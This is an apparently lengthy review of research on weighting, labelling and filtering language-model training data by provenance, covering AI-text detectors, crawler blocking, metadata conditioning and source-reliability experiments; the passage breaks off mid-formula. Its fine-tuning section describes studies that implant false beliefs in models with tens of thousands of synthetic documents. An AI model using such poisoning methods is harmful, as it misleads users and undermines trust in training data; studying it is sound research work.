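Even a correct flag may have little to do with what a weighting scheme is meant to reward. Open Pangram is designed to flag text that a model has edited, so it might flag the newspaper's article about lead in the school's water, although a reporter wrote the draft and an editor approved the final version. A flag is also weak evidence about whether a text is true. Dolezal and colleagues had people check claims from their sample of web pages and found no significant link between the monthly share of AI text and the rate of false claims. The test could easily have missed a real effect, because its fifty checkers covered only five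 articles each, or fewer than eight articles for each month of the study. The study did find that AI pages resemble one another more than human pages do, which is a reason to worry about variety in training data even if the pages are accurate.

Detectors are therefore more useful for groups of texts than for single ones. A developer who learns that a third of a source is machine-written can change how often to sample it without deciding who wrote each page. Using detectors to judge individual writers is riskier. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the story. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues report no conclusive finding either way.

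### How rarely text comes with a record

Records would make much of this guesswork unnecessary, but publishers seldom attach them. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, checked images from 502 publishers for the assertion that states whether developers may train on a file. According to its *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion*, only the IPTC itself used the assertion, on four images.

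That count covers only images and a single optional assertion, and some of the other 501 publishers may well sign their images without it. The count also doesn't directly measure signing of text, which C2PA has supported so recently that adoption is unlikely to be far along. Publication dates give a better idea of the problem. Adding one takes one line of code and no cryptography, yet 85% to 90% of the English pages in Pew's samples lack a machine-readable one.

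Publishers state their wishes when it is easy. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 55.6% of the million most visited websites have a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may collect. About a tenth of the million use it to disallow GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training text. A newer tag that marks a single page as off limits for AI appears on fewer than 0.2%. However, a robots.txt file is a poor substitute for a provenance record, because it covers permission but not origin or truth, and it isn't carried over when someone copies an article to another site.

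Licence information is often missing or unreliable even for datasets that researchers have assembled by hand, which should be much better documented than the open web. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 fine-tuning datasets. Annotators traced each dataset to its creators, looked for a licence that covered the data and not just the accompanying code, and sorted the licences by the uses they allow. On the popular hosting sites GitHub and Hugging Face, more than 70% of the licences were unspecified. Where Hugging Face did list a licence, the audit put 66% of those it analyzed in a different use category from the one listed, and the listed licence was often more permissive than the dataset's author intended.

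Wrong licences are more worrying for weighting than missing ones, because a developer who sees no licence knows to be careful but may rely on one that is wrong. Many of these errors are honest mistakes. People combine and repackage datasets many times, and each new package can drop or change the terms. The audit reduced the share of unspecified licences from 72% to 30%, so people can recover a good deal of lost provenance afterwards, but this took legal experts and a large team for fewer than two thousand datasets. Nobody could do the same for billions of web pages, though it might be feasible for the few hundred sources that matter most to a training run.

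### Whose writing filters already favor

If few texts have provenance records, weighting by those records gives more influence to whoever has them. Selection methods have favored some writers over others before. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used to select web text for GPT-3. The filter uses short runs of words to estimate whether a page is more like Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit, or more like a random page from Common Crawl.

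The team applied it to 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest when the others were held constant. Doubling the median home value was associated with a one-point increase in the average score, as was a 17-point increase in the percentage of adults with a degree. Together, the factors explained only about 14% of the variation between schools. An article's topic mattered far more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

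There is little sign that the filter also selected accurate or well-written text, which might have made these preferences acceptable. It gave similar scores to articles from news sites with good and bad records for accuracy. For essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score much better than the examiner's mark did. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, the filter favored nonfiction over poetry and plays.

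*AboutMe* (2024) examines a similar question for ordinary websites. It infers site owners' interests, occupations and locations from the pages where they describe themselves, then compares what different filters remove. Some quality filters acted as topic filters, and some tools for selecting English text missed English from certain parts of the world.

A defender of weighting can reply that a provenance record doesn't depend on style. A student editor in a poor rural district who checks an article leaves the same kind of record as one in a rich suburb, even if the article is about the school canteen. This is an advantage over the GPT-3 filter, but the student needs software that makes records. All the school newspapers in the study used the same website template. If the company behind it added signed manifests, all those schools would have them at once, while a school with a homemade website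 would have none. Early differences in weight could therefore reflect publishing software more than editorial care.

Using a site's popularity as a stand-in for human origin would be worse. The least-linked tier of sites has the highest share of AI text, but almost three quarters of its pages contain none. Giving the whole tier less weight would mostly reduce the influence of people such as the rabbit breeder.

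### When careful publishers withdraw

Weighting can only work on text that the developer has, and the publishers with the most careful editing are often the ones who withhold theirs. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets on politics and accuracy:

| Rating of the outlet | Share that blocks GPTBot |
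|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

The ratings are one organization's judgments, but a few disputed cases could not explain differences this large. Some publishers that block AI crawlers also make exceptions. The *Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, for example, block most of them but allow OpenAI's because they have licensing agreements with the company.

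The effect on training data is less clear. In FineWeb, a cleaned English version of Common Crawl, the share of text from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% in the first release from 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. The share from sites with a strongly partisan audience rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused these changes. Blocking GPTBot couldn't have caused them directly, because Common Crawl uses its own crawler, which about 9.5% of the top million sites also block.

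Giving the remaining high-accuracy outlets a weight of about 1.8 would bring their share back to 0.46%, but it wouldn't replace the text of the outlets that left. If the outlets that stayed differ from those that left in their politics or the regions they cover, the larger weight would amplify the difference. A filter that scores pages by how they read might not detect the loss. The share of FineWeb that scored well for educational quality rose slightly, from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

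Weighting might also change what publishers do. Newspapers that want to influence what models learn would have a reason to allow crawlers and sign their articles, while those that want to be paid would have a reason to hold out for more money, since a high weight would show how valuable their text is.

### Writers who can't easily get a record

Some people have good reasons to leave no record. The council employee in the article about lead would risk their job by signing anything. The best reply from a defender of this weighting is that a confirmation doesn't need the author's name. Laboratory B can test the kitchen tap no matter who first raised the alarm, and a newspaper can sign for a source whose identity it keeps secret. Writers can also sign with a key that isn't linked to their name and build a history of accurate claims under it.

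These replies don't cover everyone. A key that someone uses for years links all their posts, so one careless detail can reveal who wrote them all. A person who writes once, about an illness or a violent marriage, has no history and makes few claims that anyone else could check. The only other evidence would show that a human wrote the text, and collecting it also raises privacy problems. A weighting scheme therefore has to treat this kind of writing as it treats any other text with missing records.

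Text printed before computers has stronger evidence of human origin than almost anything published this year. A book printed in 1926 has no digital signature, but it has a publisher, a date and copies in several libraries, and no language model could have written it. A library can sign a statement that its scan matches the book on its shelf. A medical textbook from 1926 may still be dangerously out of date, however. Libraries and archives also hold mostly what powerful people chose to print and keep. Gururangan and colleagues point out that archives have favored colonial voices over those of colonized people, so giving well-catalogued text a high weight would carry that bias into the model.

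Small languages are the hardest case. A language with one newspaper has no second newsroom to confirm its stories, and detectors are least reliable in small languages. Suppose a uniform rule gives recorded text a weight of 1 and unrecorded text a weight of 0.2. If 10% of English text has records, the average English weight is 0.28. If only 0.1% of text in a small language has them, its average is about 0.20. The small language would then lose 28% of its influence relative to English, even though nobody has judged its text to be worse.

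Dividing each weight by the average for its language fixes this. Each language keeps the share it had before, and records affect only the relative weights within it. The same method works for periods, so that text from 1926 is weighted only against other text from its time. But the few recorded texts in a small language would each count about five times as much as an unrecorded one. If they all come from the government, the model will learn the language disproportionately from official writing. Capping how much weight any one publisher can gain would limit that.

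A defender can also argue that weighting should be compared with the filters developers already use, not with an imaginary neutral selection. A weighting formula is at least explicit, so a developer can calculate before training how much influence each group of writers would gain or lose. Doing this for every author would require collecting personal details, which Gururangan and colleagues warn would amount to invasive surveillance. A developer could instead try the weights on a sample for which public statistics already exist, as those researchers did with the school newspapers and census data.

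## Pretraining experiments that use the source of a text

Developers gave favored sources extra influence long before anyone proposed signed records. OpenAI repeated Wikipedia when training GPT-3, and in 2023 Meta trained LLaMA on Wikipedia about 2.5 times and on most web pages about once. Developers based such choices mainly on their opinion of each source.

In *DoReMi* (2023), Sang Michael Xie and colleagues calculated the weights instead. They trained a small model on the Pile, a public collection of 22 kinds of text, then trained another while shifting weight towards the sources on which its loss exceeded the first model's by the most. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the resulting weights scored 6.5 percentage points higher on average than one trained with the Pile's original weights. The calculation raised the share of ordinary web pages from about 11% to 61% and slightly reduced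 Wikipedia's, so a source's usefulness can differ a lot from its reputation.

More recent work shows that weights chosen with small models can fail in large ones. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes two mixtures that differed only in the weight of each source. One was weighted toward science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and the other was about half computer code. In small models, the STEM mixture gave a lower loss on STEM text. Microsoft then trained one larger model on each mixture, each with 23 billion active parameters (those used for any one token) and about 20 trillion tokens of training data. The STEM mixture led at first, but the code mixture overtook it midway through training, even on STEM text.

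The team suspects the cause was two STEM sources that were high in quality but repetitive. They made up 11.8% of the STEM mixture and 0.3% of the code mixture. A small model could learn a lot from them, while a large one may have run out of new things to learn. Texts with provenance records would at first also be a small, high-quality source, so an experiment with a small model could make provenance weighting look better than it would be at full scale.

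Microsoft now allows at most eight repetitions of any dataset. In the final mixture, the model saw the average mathematics token 5.28 times, the average web token 0.55 times and the average token of general text in other languages 0.06 times. A mathematics token therefore had almost ten times the weight of a web token and nearly 90 times that of a token of general text in another language. Such large differences in weight between sources are normal practice. But Microsoft chose these weights to reduce the loss on a set of test texts, and they don't measure which sources are right.

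### Putting the address before the text

Metadata conditioning leaves every text at its ordinary weight and adds a label. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses a simple formula to show why this might help. Suppose that all text comes from either Wikipedia or Reddit, and let $f$ be the source. Without a label, the model has to average over both possibilities:

$$p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) = \sum_f p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, f)\; p(f \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

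Suppose the next word has a probability of 0.6 if the text is from Wikipedia and 0.1 if it is from Reddit. If the opening words fit both sources equally well, the best prediction is 0.35, and the loss is about 1.05. A correct "Wikipedia" label raises the prediction to 0.6 and lowers the loss to 0.51. After a few paragraphs, the source is usually obvious from the text, so the label adds little.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested this on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their method, MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"), puts the name of the website before each document during the first 90% of training. The loss covers only the document, so the model is not trained to predict the name. The last 10%, the cooldown, uses documents without names so that people can later use the model without supplying one.

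A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, scored 56.7% on average across ten tests of knowledge and common sense. The same model trained without website names scored 55.7%, and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo needed a third less data. The cooldown was essential, because a model that saw names throughout training scored only 50.3% when tested without them.

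A one-point difference is small, given that the tests used about 1,000 questions each and the choice of questions alone gives each average a standard error of about half a point. Using the same questions for both models makes the comparison more precise, but Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per setting. The better evidence is that they found gains at every model size they tried (600 million, 1.6 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters) and on three collections of web text. The largest model was trained on only 80 billion tokens because of limited resources and unstable training.

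A user can also put a website's name in front of a question. On a test of common-sense questions, with no worked examples, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 54.7% without a name, 60.9% with the name of a trivia site and 53.6% with the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's name made toxic output less likely. Trott wanted similar control from a "true" label, but here the model is producing text that would suit a trivia site, which is usually but not always true.

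### What the scrambled addresses show

Gao and colleagues then replaced each website's name with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", using the same string for all documents from that site. The model again scored 56.7%.

The model can't connect a random string to anything in its training text about Wikipedia, and the string doesn't indicate that a site belongs to a university or a government. It shows only that certain documents belong together, and this was enough for the whole gain. To get this gain, a developer wouldn't need signatures, a record of human decisions or confirmations. The documents wouldn't even need to share a source. When a language model gave each document a short topic, such as "technology leader biography", the score was 56.6%, although generating the topics took about as much computing as training the model.

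The groups do have to be narrow enough. With only the last part of the address, such as ".org", the score was 56.2%.

It is less clear how the grouping helps. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn which groups are useful and prioritize them, or that it may simply organize what it learns better, without distinguishing good groups from bad ones. The scrambled strings don't rule out the first explanation, because the model can still learn from the documents themselves that those sharing a particular string are full of facts. The experiment therefore shows that the model doesn't need to be given a source's reputation, but not whether it infers one from the documents.

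The benchmarks are also poorly suited to detecting whether a model trusts some sources more than others, because most of their questions have agreed answers and they don't include disagreements between a reliable source and an unreliable one. Fine-tuning experiments test more directly whether models learn which source tags are reliable.

### Other labels and other positions

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of label using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Throughout training, they mixed documents that had a label in front (90%) with documents that had an empty one (10%). With full web addresses as labels, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for educational quality, or for topic and format, had no clear benefit. Adding the quality score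 to the address removed the gain.

Another study could not reproduce MeCo's result. Its MeCo-trained models scored the same as ordinarily trained ones when the test included five worked examples and slightly worse when it included none. The two studies used different data and testing software, so neither refutes the other, but the benefit depends on details that nobody has identified.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, partly reversed the finding about quality. The original quality label had only three values, because the collection leaves out pages that score below 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. With a finer, two-digit version of the score, a model trained on 60 billion tokens also matched ordinary training on 100 billion. The paper also tested putting labels after the text, so that the model has to predict them, which may push it to keep track of what kind of text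 it is reading. With the best of these labels, the model needed 80 billion tokens to match the ordinary training.

The final average scores on nine tests, with five worked examples, were:

| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 categories | 46.7 | 46.7 |
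| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five new tokens, the same for every text | 47.1 | |

The five tokens in the last row contain no information about the document, yet the model did better with them than without. Fan and colleagues found that the model used them to keep track of quality, which it had inferred from the text. A gain of 0.4 points therefore doesn't prove that a label's content helped. The score without labels also seems to come from a single run, while the scores for the better-performing settings are averages of three, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

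The last part of a web address often contains words from the page's title, so the model can lower its training loss by copying them, without learning much. The website's name alone scored 47.2 and the rest of the address alone scored 46.9, so both seem to contribute to the 47.7. Providing the address and the fine-grained quality score together sped up early training but gave no lasting improvement.

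The two studies suggest that a provenance label with a few broad grades, such as "well confirmed" and "unconfirmed", might have no effect. However, software computes the fine-grained quality score from the text itself, so the score is not evidence that fine-grained provenance labels would help.

Labels may be more useful when the right answer depends on the source. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of news, with and without labels giving each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers vary by country, such as which agency publishes the census, and named the country in a label. They measured how often the model's preference moved towards the right answer for both countries in a pair. Training with labels raised this rate from 6.0% to 7.8% for models with 1 billion parameters, and from 21.4%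 to 24.1% for models with 3 billion.

These gains are small and again come from one training run per setting. In a separate test of how well models predicted news articles, the web address alone gave most of the benefit, and country and continent added little. When the team left a continent out of the training data, no label made up for the missing articles, so labels can't replace articles from newspapers that block the crawler.

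*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a 196-billion-parameter model trained on documents with their source, language, domain and type of content placed before the text. This shows that labelling is practical at that size, but it is weak evidence that the labels improve the model.

### When labels make a model worse

The formula for Wikipedia and Reddit also suggests that a model trained with source labels may do badly when someone gives it a short prompt without one. A model that usually gets a label during training has less need to learn to infer the source from the opening words.

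*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with artificial languages. Each sentence started as one symbol. Software replaced it with two or three others, then replaced each of those, and so on for five rounds. Each round used one of two sets of rules, so there were $2^5 = 32$ possible grammars. The label showed which set applied in the first round, the first three or all five. Half the training sentences had labels and half had blanks instead.

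The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a sentence, without a label, and checked whether it could finish the sentence grammatically. The table shows the share of successes:

| Rounds described by the training labels | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
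| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given five-token prompts, the models trained with detailed labels almost always failed. They recovered with longer prompts, and some did slightly better than the model without labels. Higuchi and colleagues also tried to infer the grammar from the models' internal states, but after a short prompt they did no better than guessing for the models with detailed labels. The problem did not show up in the average loss on unlabelled text, which was about the same for all the models.

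In real text, a wrong guess about the source does less harm and seldom ruins a sentence, because English grammar is much the same on Wikipedia and Reddit. Fan and colleagues found that, on real web pages, addresses raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 when five worked examples lengthened the prompt. Without the examples, the score still rose, but only from 46.7 to 46.9.

This matters for any scheme that puts detailed records in front of training text, because people often ask chatbots short questions. The artificial-language models failed when labels left them less to infer, as more detailed labels do. Tests of provenance labels should include short, unlabelled questions, because an average over long prompts could hide poor results on short ones.

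### A marker among the junk

The clearest evidence that a label can protect useful text comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They used templates to write short biographies of invented people, giving each person's birthday, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because they generated every fact at random, they could calculate how many bits of information a model stored. A model stored about two bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, and about one bit when trained on each fact 100 times.

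They then added junk biographies, which made up seven eighths of the tokens. These came from a separate set of 100 million people, so many that most never appeared. The useful biographies made up the other eighth, and each useful fact still appeared 100 times in training. The model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20. For a model with 100 million parameters, a 20-fold drop would mean going from roughly 100 million bits to 5 million.

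Putting one special token in front of every useful biography reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The same model would then store about 50 million bits. With the token and 300 exposures, the model stored as much as it had with 100 exposures and no junk. Without the token, even 1,000 exposures did not quite make up for the junk.

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a website's name. They say the model learns on its own which names go with text worth remembering. This is attractive for provenance labelling because developers would not have to decide beforehand which sources to trust.

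However, the junk in this experiment is no less true than the useful text. Both sets of biographies are invented and come from the same templates, but they differ in how often the facts recur. Marking the junk instead of the useful text also worked, so the marker only has to separate the two kinds of text, not signal approval. When the junk repeated the same 1,000 people, it did no harm even without a marker, presumably because the model could easily memorize so few people.

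A model that gives priority to text whose facts recur could also favor propaganda, because propaganda sites repeat themselves. If a site published the same hundred falsehoods in thousands of versions, a consistent label could help the model remember them. A record of external confirmations might prevent this, but this experiment had nothing equivalent. Its results support the narrower claim that when rare, random facts crowd out useful ones, a consistent label that is easy to add can undo much of the damage.

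### Models trained only on text of restricted origin

Some developers have trained models entirely on text that meets a rule about its origin. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), by Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and colleagues, describes a collection of about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under open licences. The team used it to train two versions of Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Comma performed about as well as the LLaMA and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing.

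The result shows that a developer can build a competent small model with much stricter rules on permission, but not whether permission makes text better or worse. Openly licensed text includes a lot of government documents, scientific papers and code, and relatively few personal blogs, so a difference between Comma and Llama could come from subject matter. Kandpal and colleagues also warn of "license laundering", in which someone republishes a work under an open licence without the right to do so.

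An open licence doesn't guarantee that a person typed the text either. The Common Pile includes YouTube transcripts produced by speech-recognition software. A record for each transcript would have to list both a human speaker and a machine transcriber, and a rule that excluded all machine output would remove the transcripts.

Microsoft AI chose not to use any text generated by language models when pretraining MAI-Thinking-1, and tried to remove such text from the pages it collected. Where it used a language model to clean up pages, that model could only keep or delete existing words. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token, and Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens from the web, books, papers and public code.

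Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* calls the data "traceable" and argues that a company can't fully understand or credibly improve a model unless it can account for what shaped the model. But outsiders can trace little of the data. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) names Wikipedia, GitHub and Common Crawl, but keeps the deals with data suppliers confidential. It also dates Microsoft's own crawling from February 2024 to December 2025. A lot of new web text was already machine-written by then, so whether the crawled pages are "human-generated" depends on how well a filter removes such text.

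The restriction also covers only pretraining. Microsoft believes the text it used to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1 was written by humans, but in later training it used text from earlier versions of the model, including solutions to mathematics problems and explanations added to human-written answers. It also used conversations from its Copilot chatbot as prompts.

On four sets of unseen text, the pretrained model made better predictions than the open models Microsoft AI selected with a similar number of active parameters, and worse ones than DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which is larger. But the models also differ in design, amount of training and choice of subjects, so the comparison can't separate out the effect of the text's human origin. For example, more than half of Microsoft's mixture was code, and one of the four sets was code from Microsoft's own training software.

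A controlled test would train the same model twice, on the same subjects and number of tokens, and change only the rule about where the text may come from. For Comma, the second run would replace some openly licensed texts with similar texts that lack an open licence. For MAI-Thinking-1, the second run would put back machine-written pages of similar quality. Even a clear result would be only indirect evidence about a scheme that weights every text, because these tests are of rules that exclude text.

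### From a web address to a provenance record

Almost every web page in a training set already has a web address, which is a great advantage over provenance records, but addresses are far less informative. The newspaper's article about lead in the school's water might have the same address before and after the correction, containing only the newspaper's name and a few words from the headline. The address would not show that a language model had edited the draft, that an editor had approved the error, or that laboratory B had retested the kitchen tap.

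A web address identifies where a crawler found a text, which may not be where the text came from. If another site copies an article, the copy has that site's address. Removing duplicates can then delete the original. When Microsoft AI finds nearly the same text in two datasets, it keeps the version from whichever dataset ranks higher on a fixed list. If the list ignores provenance, this could keep an unsigned copy and delete the signed original.

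A full record also may not work as a label the way an address does. Addresses help by grouping documents, but a manifest's hashes and signatures differ for every document, so putting the whole manifest in front of the text would add mostly random characters that never recur. A developer would have to pick out fields that many documents share, such as the publisher, the type of source and the kind of check, and choose how finely to divide them. The experiments with quality scores suggest that this choice could decide whether the label has any effect.

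The missing experiment would compare three models. The first would be trained with only the publisher's name in front of each text, the second with the name and an accurate list of external confirmations, and the third with the name and the same lists shuffled among texts from the same publisher. Shuffling would keep each publisher's confirmations but attach them to the wrong articles. All three models would then be tested on claims with known answers, including claims on which confirmed and unconfirmed texts disagree. If the model with accurate lists did no better than the one with shuffled lists, the confirmations would be adding nothing beyond what the publisher's name and a longer label provide.

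## Fine-tuning experiments on trusted and distrusted sources

The marker in the junk-data experiment helped a model separate facts that recur from facts that don't. A provenance label would have to make a model learn less from text that is probably wrong, which is harder. Fine-tuning is a good way to test this because researchers can invent claims the model has never seen, label them, and check afterwards whether the model answers as if they were true. The two most relevant experiments seem to have conflicting results.

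### A tag with a track record

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, taught a model that one source was reliable and another wasn't, without ever telling it so. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". The experiment had three steps:

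1. In the first round of training, the model saw questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". It also saw definitions, as separate documents, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Here "qwerty" is a tag, one of two random strings. Definitions with one tag always fitted the answers. Definitions with the other tag never did, so one might equate "abc" with Socrates although every answer about "abc" described somebody else.
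2. In the second round, the model saw definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and no questions about them.
3. The researchers then asked about the new aliases and counted an answer as right if it fitted the definition.

The 2.8-billion-parameter model gave more correct answers about aliases defined with the reliable tag. Nothing in the second round rewarded this, and the training loss was nearly the same for both tags. Because the tags are random strings, the difference must come from what the model learned about them in the first round.

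Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant" and plot the accuracies, averaged over 20 runs, instead of listing them. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. But on that test, definitions with a brand-new tag did better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers can't explain why. The model seems to have learned to discount the unreliable tag without learning to favor the reliable one. When the researchers merged the two rounds into one, the reliable tag did come out ahead.

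The researchers also tried tags that were right only some of the time. A tag that was right half the time made no difference. When a tag was right 95% of the time, false definitions with that tag influenced the answers more than true definitions with the mostly unreliable one. With provenance labels, a careful newspaper's error about "the school's taps" could therefore do more damage than the same error on an anonymous blog. In these experiments, "reliable" also means only that the definitions agree with other training text. The researchers themselves warn that websites that consistently support one another's conspiracy theory could earn the same trust.

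Another weakness of the main experiment is that text with the bad tag was always false. A model that saw "abc is Socrates" under this tag and correctly learned that "abc" is not Socrates would score badly on the final test. A low score could therefore mean that the model treats the tag as "not", rather than that it learns less from the text. Real unreliable sources are right much of the time, so a model can't simply reverse what they claim.

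The effect first became noticeable at a billion parameters, and it mostly vanished unless the person's name came last in the definition. It also weakened as batch size increased, which is a concern because developers train large models with large batches. The cause is unclear, since larger batches also made the model worse at the whole task. The team also found the effect in several other language models, in a small image model, and in tests using facts about books and films. Direct replications by other teams are hard to find.

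### Documents openly labelled false

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, October 2025) reports tests with warnings in plain English. The researchers' standard method starts with a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model writes about 40,000 documents that treat the claim as true, including imitation news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then fine-tune another model, usually Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They count the model as believing the claim if its answers treat the claim as true. To test this, they ask about the claim directly, set tasks in which it matters, and have a second model argue against it.

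In one variation, every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. Both warnings reduced belief in egregious claims, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. When the researchers asked models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the warnings and identified the documents as false, but this ability did not stop them from learning the claims.

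Apparent authority made no clear difference either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular, and belief stayed about the same. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief somewhat on a few tests, but this rewriting also made the documents more generic.

One kind of label did work. The researchers turned the material into conversations and began each with an instruction telling the model that the claims were false but that it must pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer treated the claims as true. They suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The method helped less with documents, so it may not carry over to pretraining. It also requires the developer to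 know which text is false, which a missing provenance record can't establish.

A small side experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues also suggests that a model can learn an association from a statement that explicitly denies it. They trained a model only on the new definitions, with "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The "is" definitions had more effect than the "is not" definitions when the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, but not when they asked about facts such as where the person lived.

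### What could reconcile the two results

Both experiments found that a model can learn from text marked as unreliable, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Krasheninnikov's model, too, learned something from the bad definitions, and this slightly lowered its accuracy in the first round. The experiments differ mainly in how much the mark helped.

The models probably responded differently because only Krasheninnikov's had training evidence about which tags were reliable. It saw about 1,000 definitions with each tag, and the answers to five training questions about each person showed whether the definition was right. Using the tags made those answers easier to predict. Slocum's model had only the ordinary meaning of the warning to go on. Several hundred tokens that confidently repeated the claim followed each warning. Learning the claim made the next document easier to predict,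 while heeding the warning had no such benefit anywhere in the training text.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) provides some evidence that models learn what a label means from many examples. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim in a special field before each document. They then put a new false claim in the field and asked the model about it. Before training, the model treated such a claim as its own knowledge 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

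This is only indirect support, because the training taught the model to trust a field, whereas a warning has to teach distrust. The field was also still in the prompt during the test, so the result shows how the model uses a label, not how much it learns from labelled text. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the model gave them up more easily under challenge than models each trained on a single claim. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 of these single-claim models with a version of Slocum's basic method, and they also treated the false claims as true. This supports the finding that synthetic documents can implant a claim, but none of those documents carried a warning.

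The number of documents may also explain part of the difference. For the more plausible claims, Slocum and colleagues found that 10,000 documents were enough for strong belief on the simpler tests. If a warning made each document count for only a quarter as much, 40,000 documents with warnings would have about the same effect as 10,000 without them, and the warning would appear to do nothing. Belief in egregious claims, the ones for which the warnings had a visible effect, kept rising up to 40,000 documents. This is consistent with the explanation, although egregious claims also contradict more of what the model has already learned. In Krasheninnikov's second round, by contrast, each new definition was one short line that the model saw ten times.

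Both explanations could be right, and one experiment could test each of them. Researchers would first train a model on hundreds of claims with warnings, along with text showing that those claims were false. They would then add a new claim with the same warning, varying the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. If this experience matters, the warning should work better than it did for Slocum, even with many documents. If the number of documents matters, even a warning the model hasn't been trained on should help when there are few.

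If experience does matter, training text needs evidence of how often unconfirmed claims turn out wrong, as well as a field such as "unconfirmed". The newspaper's correction about the school's taps provides this evidence only if the developer keeps both versions of the article. Removing near-duplicates might delete one of them.

### Conflicting sources in a prompt

A model is also given sources after training, for example when a search tool puts several web pages in its prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?* (January 2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested how 13 open models handle sources that disagree. They showed each model two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one fact, and the model had to choose between the two versions. They measured how much naming a source for each table changed the probability of each answer.

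The models favored government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. This ranking was easy to overturn:

| What the model saw against one government table | Average shift | Preferred source |
|---|---|---|
| The same social media user's table, twice | 30 points | Social media |
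| Identical tables from two social media users | 34 points | Social media |
| One table that names both users | 6 points | Government |

The models responded strongly to a second copy of the text and hardly at all to a second name, the opposite of what would be expected under Bayes' rule. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but in most cases didn't fully restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they also fine-tuned one small model to give the same answer with and without the repetition. This reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

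The models in that study had to answer at once, without working through the problem. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested small models that reason before they answer. The models saw multiple-choice questions with four options and a hint from a source of stated accuracy. The factor from truth discovery, $nA/(1-A)$, shows what such a hint is worth. With three wrong options and an accuracy of 25%, it is

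$$\frac{3 \times 0.25}{0.75} = 1,$$

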